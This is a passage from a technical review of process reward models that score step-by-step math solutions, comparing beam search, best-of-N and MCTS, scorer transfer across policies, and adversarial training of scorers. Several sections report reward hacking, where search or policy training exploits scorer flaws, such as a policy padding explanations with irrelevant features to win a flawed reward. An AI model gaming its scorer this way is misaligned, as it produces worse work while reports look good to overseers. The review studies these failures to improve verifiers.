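### Scores near the end and scores near the start

Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the scorer's output at each point in a solution and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the scorer rates unfinished solutions poorly, and that this limits any search that depends on those ratings. The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the scorer's training questions, than on the other problem sets. For the last score in a solution, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH but only 0.35 on Minerva Math.

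Even a perfect scorer's correlation with the outcome would fall somewhat with distance from the end, because a sound prefix can still go wrong later. Suppose that, ten steps before the end, half the prefixes have an 80% chance of leading to a right answer and the other half have a 40% chance. A scorer that gave exactly these probabilities would correlate with the outcome at only 0.41. The measured 0.37 might therefore come from a bad scorer or from an outcome that is still open. The 0.5 near the end is harder to explain by an open outcome, since the answer is almost settled by then and a perfect scorer would come close to 1.

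A weak signal, whatever its cause, is a problem for a search that has to discard prefixes early. The cause matters for retraining, because hard negatives can correct the scorer's misjudgements but can't remove the uncertainty about steps that the policy hasn't written yet.

These results suggest that negatives mined with best-of-8 should help MCTS more than they help greedy or beam search, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. The MCTS in this study and best-of-8 with the last-score rule both use only the scores of finished solutions, so the mined negatives correct the scores that MCTS relies on. Greedy and beam search also rank prefixes many steps from the end. Best-of-8 mining finds an early prefix that scores too high only if the whole solution also ends with a high score.

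The prediction is only about which search gains more. MCTS concentrates its completions below prefixes with good averages, so after many rounds it may produce finished solutions that eight independent samples would almost never include, and best-of-8 negatives might not cover them. The prediction also fails for tree searches that score unfinished prefixes, such as lookahead search. In the invented transfer table, best-of-8 negatives left the false-positive rate at 58% under beam search and 59% under MCTS. In a real table, the MCTS figure should be clearly lower than the beam search figure.

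### Repeated sampling overtakes beam search

Cinquin and colleagues tested each search at only one or two budgets. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) varied the budget in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* and found that beam search loses its advantage as the budget grows.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and tested each with two kinds of scorer. One was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd step labels. The other was an outcome value model, which learns only from final answers and estimates the chance that a prefix will lead to a correct one. Their beam search kept b prefixes, generated eight continuations of each, and finished with b complete solutions. They compared it with repeated sampling, in which the policy generates b solutions independently, without a scorer.

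The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is right. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points at b = 1, but it was behind at b = 16 and trailed by about 5 points at b = 32. On the harder MATH problems, search with the outcome value model lost its lead at b = 4 and trailed by about 20 points at b = 32.

The next table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Level 5 is the hardest. In the last two rows, none of the training problems came from the level tested.

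| Problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, held out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
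| Level 5, held out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, the losses generally grow with difficulty, although the PRM's losses peak at level 4. The PRM does worse than the outcome value model at every level. Yu and colleagues suspect noise and missing labels in its training data, so the gap may not be strong evidence about PRMs in general.

The comparison favors beam search because it matches the number of finished solutions, not the computation. At b = 32, the beam ranks 256 candidates at each step, so repeated sampling could write 256 solutions instead of 32 with roughly the same amount of generated text.

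### Failures of selection

Yu and colleagues then looked for where each failed search went wrong, but only for the outcome value model with eight kept prefixes and 64 candidates per step. They had the policy complete each prefix 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and called the prefix valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. They counted a failure as one of generation if the policy wrote no valid prefix at some step, and as one of selection if valid prefixes were available but the search kept none of them. Selection accounted for 77–89% of failures, depending on the policy and the problem set.

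Those percentages depend on a rough test of validity. A sound prefix from which the policy succeeds 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 completions and being counted as invalid. If the policy recovers from the false line 5x = 6x − 7 once in a hundred attempts, that line has about a 15% chance of being counted as valid. A selection failure therefore means that the search dropped every prefix from which the policy was seen to succeed. It does not identify a particular wrong step that the scorer rated too highly.

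Beam search can fail even with exact scores. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the scores are exact averages over the policy's completions, and beam search still misses the best solution unless its width grows exponentially with length. For a 20-token output, every width up to 512 fails. This failure does not occur when answers are simply right or wrong, because the prefix with the best chance of success always has some extension with at least as good a chance, although the policy still has to generate that extension.

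Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256 and recorded how often the scorer kept at least one valid prefix. A perfect selector would have succeeded on more problems as the pool grew, but the scorer improved slightly, levelled off or got worse, depending on the setting. This fits the extreme-value effect, in which a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong candidates with inflated scores. Keeping more prefixes narrowed the gap between the scorer and a perfect selector, but even keeping 16 did not close it.

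### Lost diversity looks like a bad scorer

Coverage falls when the scorer picks invalid prefixes, but also when it picks similar ones. Suppose a quarter of the candidates at some step are valid. Eight chosen at random include at least one valid prefix about 90% of the time. Now suppose a scorer fills all eight places with near-copies of one prefix, which is valid 60% of the time. Each prefix it picks is far more likely to be valid than a random one (60% against 25%), but the eight include a valid prefix only 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for random choice.

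Something like this seems to have happened. As a possible remedy, Yu and colleagues replaced the top-eight rule with random selection weighted by score, using a temperature setting to control how much the scores mattered. At a temperature of 10, scores between 0 and 1 have almost no influence, since the best candidate is at most about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as the worst. Even this setting kept a valid prefix more often than the top-eight rule, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both held-out levels.

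The scores have some value, since the same scorer gave beam search a clear lead when the search returned only one solution. The top-ranked prefixes probably resemble one another and fail together, and maximin search tries to counter this kind of shared error.

Coverage can also overstate the accuracy a user would see, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions from repeated sampling is right, even one the scorer would rank last. Yu and colleagues note that coverage is an upper limit on final accuracy, and that the two are equal only when something can reliably pick out the right solution, as in formal theorem proving. So the crossover does not show that best-of-32 would beat a beam that returns 32 solutions once the same scorer has to choose among them.

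The two causes need different fixes, because hard negatives can lower the score of a bad prefix but don't stop a beam from filling up with copies of a good one.

### An earlier result with the opposite pattern

In 2024, Snell and colleagues had already found that beam search was well ahead of best-of-N in final accuracy at small budgets but often fell below it at larger ones, up to 256 solutions. They used a PaLM 2 policy, a PRM trained on that policy's own rollouts, and 500 problems from MATH.

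They also sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

This looks like the reverse of what Yu and colleagues found, since their largest losses were on hard problems. The difference in measures probably explains much of this. On an easy problem, nearly any batch of samples contains a right answer, so coverage has little room to fall, but a strong search can still select a wrong answer that the scorer overrates. On a hard problem, independent samples occasionally include a right answer, and coverage counts it even if the scorer would never rank it first. This suggests that easy problems are a good place to collect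 negatives for errors that beam search exploits and best-of-N does not.

Lookahead search generally did worst at equal budgets. Snell and colleagues suggest two reasons, the computation used by the extra steps and heavier exploitation of the scorer, but their comparison does not separate them. They counted each solution from a search that looks k steps ahead as k + 1 toward the budget, so with k = 3 a budget of 256 allowed only 64 solutions. Lookahead's poor result is therefore weak evidence that a stronger search finds more of the scorer's errors.

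### How much of the loss comes from the final choice

A more recent paper, *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), separates the search from the final choice of answer. It used the same scorer as Cinquin and colleagues with a smaller policy, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. The beam search kept five prefixes, tried five continuations of each, and ranked the results by the product of their step scores. It then returned either the top-scoring solution or the majority answer among the five finished solutions. The alternative was to sample 25 solutions independently and choose the answer by a weighted vote, with weights set by the scorer.

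| Benchmark | One sample | Weighted vote over 25 samples | Beam search, top score | Beam search, majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 70.6% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6% | 43.6% | 38.5% | 41.1% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 49.8% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 44.2% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Average | 47.9% | 59.4% | 46.0% | 57.0% |

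Beam search with the top-score rule did worse on average than taking a single sample with no scorer. The loss was greatest outside mathematics, where the scorer had not been trained. But a majority vote over the finished beams recovered 11.0 of the 13.4 points that separated beam search from the weighted vote. The beams often contained the right answer, but the scorer ranked a wrong one first. Most of the apparent disadvantage of beam search in this test therefore came from selecting the final answer, a step that best-of-N also requires.

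That makes transfer look somewhat more promising. Best-of-N mining collects overrated finished solutions, so it might repair part of this loss even if it did nothing for early prefixes. However, the finished solutions in a beam are not ordinary samples, and Fadeeva and colleagues did not retrain the scorer.

Fadeeva and colleagues also raised the number of prefixes and continuations together, from 1 to 8, on subsets of 100 problems. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH. With step scores, its accuracy began to fall when both numbers reached about five on OlympiadBench and three on ScienceQA. Dalal and colleagues had predicted this decline but did not observe it with a PRM. The exact turning points deserve little weight because the subsets are small and Fadeeva and colleagues were promoting a rival method, with beam search as a baseline.

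### High-scoring steps that mining would miss

Snell and colleagues print beam search outputs with a score for every step. These suggest that some of what a search exploits would never become a hard negative, because it occurs in solutions with correct answers. One problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The solution reaches the correct answer, 40, in a line that the scorer gives 0.92. The policy then writes that it is done (0.91), that this is the final answer (0.90) and an empty step (0.91), before repeating much the same lines. In another example, the solution restates its correct answer of 1600 several times, with scores above 0.9.

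An answer check would pass both solutions. A judge who marks each step right or wrong would find nothing false in the padding, so the padding would not enter the training data as an error.

Padding can do harm when it comes before the answer, though not when it comes after. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step that restates the problem or lists its constraints can get a high score for correctness without bringing the solution any closer. They trained a second scorer, starting from the same PRM, to predict how often the policy would reach the right answer from each prefix. With this scorer and the top-score rule, beam search averaged 58.7% instead of 46.0%. Fixing some of the errors that beam search exploits may therefore require a different training target, which more negatives of the usual kind would not provide.

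Mining can also miss steps that are plainly wrong. In one output from Snell and colleagues, on a geometric sequence problem, beam search kept a line claiming that the decimal expansion of 255/512 contains no 7s. The claim is irrelevant and false, since 255/512 is 0.498046875. The scorer gave it only 0.10, but beam search ranks candidates against others for the same question, so it can keep a low-scoring bad step if the other candidates score no better. A mining loop that keeps the highest-scoring errors across all questions would miss this one, as would a transfer table that counts a step as accepted only above 0.5.

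## One fixed scorer when the policy changes

Developers often keep using a scorer after replacing the policy that supplied its training data. The new policy may be a model from another family, a stronger model, or the old policy after further training, perhaps against the same scorer. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, call a scorer on-policy if it was trained on solutions from the model it now scores, and offline if it was trained on another model's. Training a new PRM for every policy is expensive, so developers have a strong reason to use an offline one.

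As with a change of search, testing an unchanged scorer on a new policy can't show whether hard negatives from the old policy would have prevented the scorer's errors. Most of these tests report final accuracy but not false positives.

### Scorers and policies from different families

Liu and colleagues combined seven open scorers with policies from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MATH-500 and AIME'24. They ran best-of-N, beam search, and a variant of beam search that splits the beam into independent subtrees, mostly with budgets from 4 to 256. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math scorers improved a lot as the budget grew. Search guided by the Math-Shepherd scorer or by two scorers from the RLHFlow project stayed poor and did worse than a majority vote, which needs no scorer. Switching the policy to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed little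 about which scorers did well and which did poorly.

Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise poorly across policies, but that pattern is only weak support for the claim. If the match between scorer and policy were decisive, the Qwen scorers should have judged Llama's solutions poorly. The RLHFlow scorers are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet they guided that model badly. Perhaps some scorers are better than others, and the study finds that accuracy under search rises with a scorer's measured skill at judging steps. Mismatch may still play a part, because the scorers that failed were trained on Mistral and DeepSeek solutions, so both test policies were new to them. Separating the two explanations would require training a scorer by the same recipe on Llama's own solutions.

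Snell and colleagues did something close to this. After best-of-N easily exploited their PRM800K scorer, they trained another on PaLM 2's own solutions, with 16 solutions per question and 16 rollouts from every step. The new scorer was good enough for their search experiments, but they had also switched from human labels to rollout labels, so we can't credit the improvement to the policy match alone. Liu and colleagues also point out that a scorer trained on PRM800K but built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generalises better than scorers built on Mistral and Llama, so training on another model's solutions evidently doesn't by itself make a scorer unusable.

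The two RLHFlow scorers show more clearly what a scorer picks up from its source policy. Both start from the same Llama model, but one was trained on Mistral's solutions and the other on DeepSeek's. Mistral's solutions averaged 237 tokens, with 47 per step, and DeepSeek's averaged 333, with 58 per step. With the same policy and nominal budget, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained scorer used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the Mistral-trained one. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the Mistral-trained scorer gave high scores to short solutions with wrong answers. They suspect that the scorers absorbed the typical length of their training solutions, though they did not test this by changing length alone. Hard negatives mined from a terse policy would likewise include few long solutions that the scorer overrates.

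A poor match also seems to hurt some searches more than others. Best-of-N was usually the best method with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow scorers, while step-by-step search did better with the Skywork and Qwen scorers. Liu and colleagues explain that a scorer facing unfamiliar steps makes a bad choice at every step of a beam search, but only once in best-of-N. If they are right, measuring the effects of a new search and a new policy separately and adding them won't predict how a scorer will do when both change.

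### A stronger policy than the scorer has seen

In the same study, the best method shifted from step-by-step search to best-of-N as the policy grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For 72-billion-parameter policies, best-of-N performed best at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues think large models reason well enough not to need help with each step. The scorer may also be worse at judging a strong policy's unfinished solutions, and accuracy figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

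The next table compares majority voting with the best scorer-guided strategy for each policy on MATH-500. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the net share of majority-voting errors that the scorer-guided strategy removed.

| Policy | Majority vote | Best scorer-guided strategy | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.0% | 66.2% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4% | 78.2% | 48% |
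| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 80.6% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.2% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68.4% | 85.6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0% | 87.6% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 91.0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.6% | 91.0% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.0% | 90.6% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2% | 91.8% | 36% |

The gain in percentage points has to shrink as accuracy nears 100%, but the share of errors removed shrinks too, from about 55% to about a third. Either the scorers are less useful with strong policies, or the errors that remain are harder for any scorer. Scorers may also work better with policies from their own model family. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B do about equally well by majority vote, but guidance removes 42% of Llama's errors and 54% of Qwen's, and the strongest scorers in the study come from Qwen models. The difference could also arise because Qwen's samples contain a right answer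 more often.

Liu and colleagues also report a more encouraging result: a 7-billion-parameter scorer performed strongly with a 72-billion-parameter policy. But Qwen2.5-72B gets more than 80% of its attempts right on 76% of the MATH-500 problems, so a scorer has few chances to do harm there.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran an older test in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024). They collected training data from two policies, Mistral-MetaMath-7B and DeepSeek-math-7B-instruct. Each policy generated 15 solutions per problem, then completed each solution 16 times from every step. The team trained scorers on these data with three kinds of label and tested them with best-of-N, ranking solutions by their lowest step score.

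The scorer trained on Mistral's data still helped when DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a stronger model, wrote the solutions, but accuracy rose more slowly with N than for Mistral. The scorer trained on DeepSeek's data scored solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which gets 66.2% on MATH-500 with a single sample. The table shows how MATH-500 accuracy changed from best-of-4 to best-of-32.

| Source of the scorer's data | Policy tested | Entropy-regularized label | Soft label | Hard label |
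| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-MetaMath | The same | 34.8 → 40.5% | 33.9 → 38.8% | 34.4 → 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-math-instruct | The same | 50.8 → 53.1% | 50.2 → 51.2% | 50.5 → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-math-instruct | OpenMath2 | 69.1 → 70.3% | 67.5 → 68.8% | 69.2 → 69.6% |

The scorer added about 4 points at best to the stronger policy, and most of that came with the first four samples. Between 16 and 64 samples, accuracy fell by about a point with the soft and hard labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that selection finds wrong solutions that the scorer rates highly.

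The second row makes it doubtful that the new policy was the cause. Accuracy grew slowly there too, and the same group saw hacking at large N, even though the scorer was trained on DeepSeek's own solutions. A smaller scorer with 1 billion parameters, trained and tested on Mistral, peaked at 37.0% with 16 samples and fell to 36.3% with 64. So a weak scorer can make the curve flatten or dip even when the policy stays the same. The comparison lacks a scorer trained on OpenMath2's own solutions.

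### Labels that depend on the policy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the slow gains, in which the scorer underrates steps instead of overrating them. Mistral often fails to finish from a step where a stronger model could succeed. That step then gets a low rollout label, and the scorer learns to reject it regardless of which model wrote it.

The algebra problem has such a step. A solver can write the numerator as 2k and the denominator as 5k, so that 5k = 6k − 7, which gives k = 7 and a numerator of 14. This setup is correct, but a weak policy may make a mistake later or give 7 as the answer. Suppose it reaches 14 in 1 of 16 rollouts, and a stronger policy does so in 10 of 16.

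A soft label is the share p of rollouts that succeed. A hard label, in the Math-Shepherd version, is 1 if any rollout succeeds. The entropy-regularized label lies between the two:

label = (1/η) ln(1 − p + p·e^η)

It equals the soft label when η is near 0 and approaches the hard label when η is very large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used η = 2 for the Mistral data and η = 10 for the DeepSeek data.

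| Label for the 2k and 5k opening | Weak policy, 1 of 16 | Strong policy, 10 of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Entropy-regularized, η = 2 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Entropy-regularized, η = 10 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 |
| Logical error in the step? | No | No |

Chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the policies. With 16 rollouts, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.2% to 30% for the weak policy and from 35% to 85% for the strong one. Both soft labels are correct, but each estimates the success rate of a different policy.

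Suppose the current scorer gives the opening 0.7. A developer who mines with the weak policy and soft labels will record the opening as a hard negative, because its label is only 0.06, and retraining will lower the score. If the strong policy then takes over, the scorer will reject a prefix that leads to the right answer more than half the time. Retraining will have introduced this error even though the scorer fit its labels correctly. A person or model judge looking for logical errors would not have marked the opening as a negative.

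The opposite mistake happens when a strong policy recovers from the false line 5x = 6x − 7 in 10 of 16 rollouts. The soft label is then 0.63, so mining skips the line. The hard label is worse here because a single recovery is enough to mark the line as good. Hard labels agree across policies in the table because this criterion is so easy to meet.

A label for logical error therefore stays valid when the policy changes, although the scorer may still misjudge the new policy's steps because its training data included nothing like them. Rollout labels have the advantage of reflecting how likely the policy that produced them is to finish from a given step. A beam search with the weak policy should avoid the 2k opening because that policy can hardly ever finish from it, but a purely logical label would not mark the opening as a step to avoid.

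One compromise, which none of these studies tries, is to keep the old prefixes and recompute their labels with the new policy. Relabeling a whole training set takes a lot of compute. For each policy, Zhang, Wang and colleagues generated about 24 million completions to get 1.5 million step labels. At the same rate, 5,000 mined prefixes would need only 80,000 completions.

Checking rollout labels with a model judge might also help. Liu and colleagues compared ways to choose the final answer, including picking the solution whose lowest step score was highest. With a Skywork scorer, this method gave 83.0%, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote over the same search's solutions. With a Qwen2.5-Math scorer, the figures were 87.4% and 87.6%. Liu and colleagues credit the Qwen team's use of a model judge to remove wrong steps that rollouts had labelled as right. The two scorers differ in other ways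 too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Further training of the same policy

Training the policy can make a fixed scorer out of date even when the scorer plays no part in that training. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned their PaLM 2 model to revise its own earlier wrong attempts at a problem. The PRM they had trained on the original model's solutions was less effective on the revised ones, so they trained a new scorer on the revision model's output. To save money, they made it an outcome model, which learns only whether whole solutions are right. It beat the PRM on the revised solutions. On the original model's solutions, the PRM beat an outcome model by a margin that grew with the number of samples.

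The reversal is fairly good evidence that the change of policy caused the damage. The new scorer had one other advantage, since its input included the earlier attempts, but a separate test showed that this helped only slightly.

Training a policy against the scorer is a harsher test, though a small amount can be harmless. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had each policy write 16 solutions per question, kept the one their scorer rated highest, and fine-tuned the policy on those solutions. With entropy-regularized labels, accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 32.5% for Mistral and from 42.8% to 44.7% for DeepSeek. With soft labels, DeepSeek did not improve. They did not measure how many of the fine-tuned policies' wrong steps the scorer would accept, so the scorer may have become less reliable even as accuracy rose.

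Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that longer training can go badly wrong. They used a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model was given a request with ten features and had to name the ones that explained why an access-control rule allowed or blocked it. The true reward favoured explanations that named all the relevant features and no others. The flawed scorer checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise naming irrelevant ones.

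Over 150 steps of training against the flawed scorer, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out cases, while the flawed scorer's reward was 0.940 at the end. A typical explanation late in training named eight features when three determined the outcome. A second run ended with a true reward of 0.639. Two control runs, trained on the true reward, reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The scorer did not change throughout. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had tested it on a fixed set of explanations and found that it scored the worse of two higher about 21% of the time. Training changed how often the policy produced the kind of explanation the scorer misjudges. A false-positive rate measured on the old policy's output can therefore be accurate and still badly underestimate the rate after training.

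Random errors did about as much harm. When a scorer misread each feature as named or not named with a probability of 15%, two runs ended with true rewards of 0.678 and 0.648. But the rewards this scorer assigned were also low, at 0.515 and 0.346 late in training, so a developer would have known that something was wrong, unlike with the systematic flaw.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the original experiments, the flawed scorer lowered true reward by 0.218 relative to the controls. In ten runs with different software, and with variations in the model and training setup, the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and exceeded two standard errors in seven. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller drops, including the precision of the weights, but none accounted for them. In one comparison, extra preparation raised the initial true reward of Phi-3.5-mini from 0.672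 to 0.764, and the drop grew from 0.017 to 0.087. The weaker version may not have been capable enough to exploit the flaw.

This scorer was a hand-written rule, not a trained PRM, so the experiment cannot show how a learned scorer treats steps unlike its training data. It does suggest that negatives mined before training might still help afterwards if the starting model already has the flaw that training makes worse. The starting model already named five or six features on average, so mining then would probably have turned up some padded explanations. If training on those examples had taught a learned scorer to penalise padding in general, the policy would have had less to gain from padding more. If the starting model had not padded its explanations, early mining would have missed the problem.

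### Good scorers that appear to fail

A falling score on a new policy's output does not always mean that the scorer has become worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study tasks in which success requires two conditions, F and M, and a scorer checks only F. They measure the scorer by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting half. Let q be the share of failures that satisfy F and fail only on M. Then

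AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where A_own is the AUC against failures that break F, and A_cross is the AUC against failures that satisfy F. A perfect checker of F has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is only 0.5, because it has no way to distinguish a success from a failure that also satisfies F. Its overall AUC is therefore 1 − q/2.

If a scorer checks perfectly whether a solver has multiplied out brackets correctly, and the old policy's failures are mostly bracket slips (q = 0.2), the scorer's AUC is 0.90. A better policy rarely makes those slips, and nearly all its failures come from misreading the denominator as 3x + 7. With q = 0.95, the AUC drops to 0.53, barely above chance, although the scorer hasn't changed.

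Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, where F was whether the answer appeared in the required format. After training, the policy's success rate per sample rose from 30% to 65%, and q rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The format scorer's overall AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but its AUC against format failures stayed above 0.99. A transfer test across policies has the same problem if it reports only one overall figure. It should separate the kinds of error, or at least record how often each policy makes them.

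When a scorer's AUC falls, retraining it on the new policy's output can backfire, as the second experiment shows. Language models designed signal-processing programs for heart recordings, and criterion F required a valid program to stay within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. The original scorer recognised violations perfectly. Further training then taught the policies to stay within the limits, so no failure violated F in any Llama test pool that could be evaluated.

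Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the scorer in three ways and retested it on the original policies' programs. The figures are AUCs for distinguishing programs that meet the limits from programs that break them.

| Retraining data | Llama, neural network | Llama, boosted trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, boosted trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original scorer) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
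| New policy's programs, labelled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New policy's programs, labelled correctly for F | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus as many of the old policy's programs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Labels for overall success did the most harm, because the scorer learned to confuse F with everything else that makes a program fail. Correct labels avoided most of the loss, but a scorer can't learn where the limits lie from data with almost no violations. Adding the old policy's programs removed the loss completely.

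Retraining on overall success also damaged the scorers' performance on programs by Gemma, a policy that had supplied no data. Their AUCs on these programs were between 0.49 and 0.71, while scorers retrained with the old programs stayed at 0.998 or higher. When the damaged scorers filtered programs in a best-of-16 selection, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

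Cieślak and Łubiński retrained small classifiers that judged a fixed technical constraint, not a scorer the size of a language model. A large PRM might forget less. But the result gives a reason to keep the old negatives when adding ones mined from a new policy. DAgger also adds new data to the data it already has.

A smaller test on short texts, designed after the earlier results were known, is relevant to choosing which old examples to keep. The scorer had to recognise annoyance, but its training data contained only eight annoyed texts, and its AUC was 0.545. Adding 80 random examples raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed texts raised it to 0.606.

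## Scorers trained on hard negatives and tested outside the setting that produced them

Retraining a scorer on wrong steps from one source and then using it with another comes closer to testing transfer than the experiments with unchanged scorers. Three groups have done something like this, with wrong examples from a model trained to deceive the scorer, from rearranged solutions, and from a policy's ordinary samples. None of the three collected their examples by running a search against the scorer.

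### An adversary that writes the wrong steps

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) replaces the mining search with a second model, a generator. The method, APRM, starts from the worked solutions that come with the MATH training problems. The generator rewrites a correct step, trying to introduce an error that the scorer will miss. The scorer classifies the rewritten step as correct or incorrect, given the question and the earlier steps. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B, and an automatic checker decides whether the rewritten step is actually wrong.

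| Rewritten step | Scorer's verdict | Generator's payoff | Scorer's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

If 90% of the generator's steps are wrong and the scorer accepts 40% of those, the generator's average payoff is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26. If all its steps were wrong, its payoff would equal the scorer's false-positive rate on them. The generator therefore learns to raise the same rate that a transfer table measures, but only on its own steps.

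Training alternates between the two models, with five updates each. Half of the steps the scorer trains on are original correct steps, and half are wrong steps from the current generator and its earlier versions. Keeping the earlier errors is meant to prevent forgetting, as the old programs did for the classifiers of Cieślak and Łubiński. Both models are also penalized for drifting from their starting point and rewarded for varied output.

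One printed example shows the errors becoming subtler. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces are doubled, and if it is even, the even faces are halved. The question is how likely the second roll is to be a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly found that the chance is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it weighted the two equally and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the first roll is twice as likely to be even as odd.

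Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium, a state in which neither model can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but they do not claim that training reaches it. Their proof of fast convergence assumes that the penalties on each player are enough to make the game stable. This assumption holds when one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not in general, and APRM is not such a game because both players lose when the scorer rejects a step that is still correct. *SPC* (2025) describes a similar contest between a "sneaky generator" and a critic, in which the winner of each round gets a positive reward and the loser a negative one.

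Even at equilibrium, the scorer would only be the best response to this generator's errors. Beam search could still find others.

### How the checker can mislabel steps

The checker first requires each rewritten step to be similar to the original in length and wording. It then compares their algebraic forms, evaluates both at sample values, and looks for problems such as division by zero, a theorem used outside its conditions, or inconsistent units. In its ICML 2026 summary, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* stresses that these checks run automatically, without a person or a large AI judge.

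These checks are rules of thumb and could reject a correct step written in a different form. Suppose the original step is 5x = 6x − 14 and the generator doubles both sides to get 10x = 12x − 28. The new line is true, but a check that subtracts one algebraic expression from the other may find a difference and mark the line wrong. The generator would then get +1 whenever the scorer rightly accepted the line, and the scorer would learn to reject it.

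The late die example shares few words with the step it is supposed to replace, so it seems to break the checker's limit on how much of the text may change.

Juneja and colleagues report no error rate for the checker, but there is some indirect evidence that its labels are useful. On a subset of PRM800K, the scorer trained on them matched human labels with higher precision and recall than the other scorers tested.

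### Four solvers that supplied no training data

Juneja and colleagues then used the scorer to guide four solvers, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and two open models from OpenAI, with at most five candidates per step. None of these solvers had written any of the errors used to train the scorer. The comparisons included Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several possible next steps without a trained scorer, and ReST-MCTS, whose scorer learns from data gathered by Monte Carlo tree search. Juneja and colleagues rebuilt ReST-MCTS on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

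The next table gives plain averages of the published scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Solver | Tree of Thoughts | ReST-MCTS | APRM | ReST-MCTS gain over Tree of Thoughts | APRM gain over Tree of Thoughts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 52.9% | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 80.3% | 83.2% | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.8% | 79.9% | 81.8% | +2.2 | +4.1 |
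| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 83.3% | +1.8 | +4.4 |

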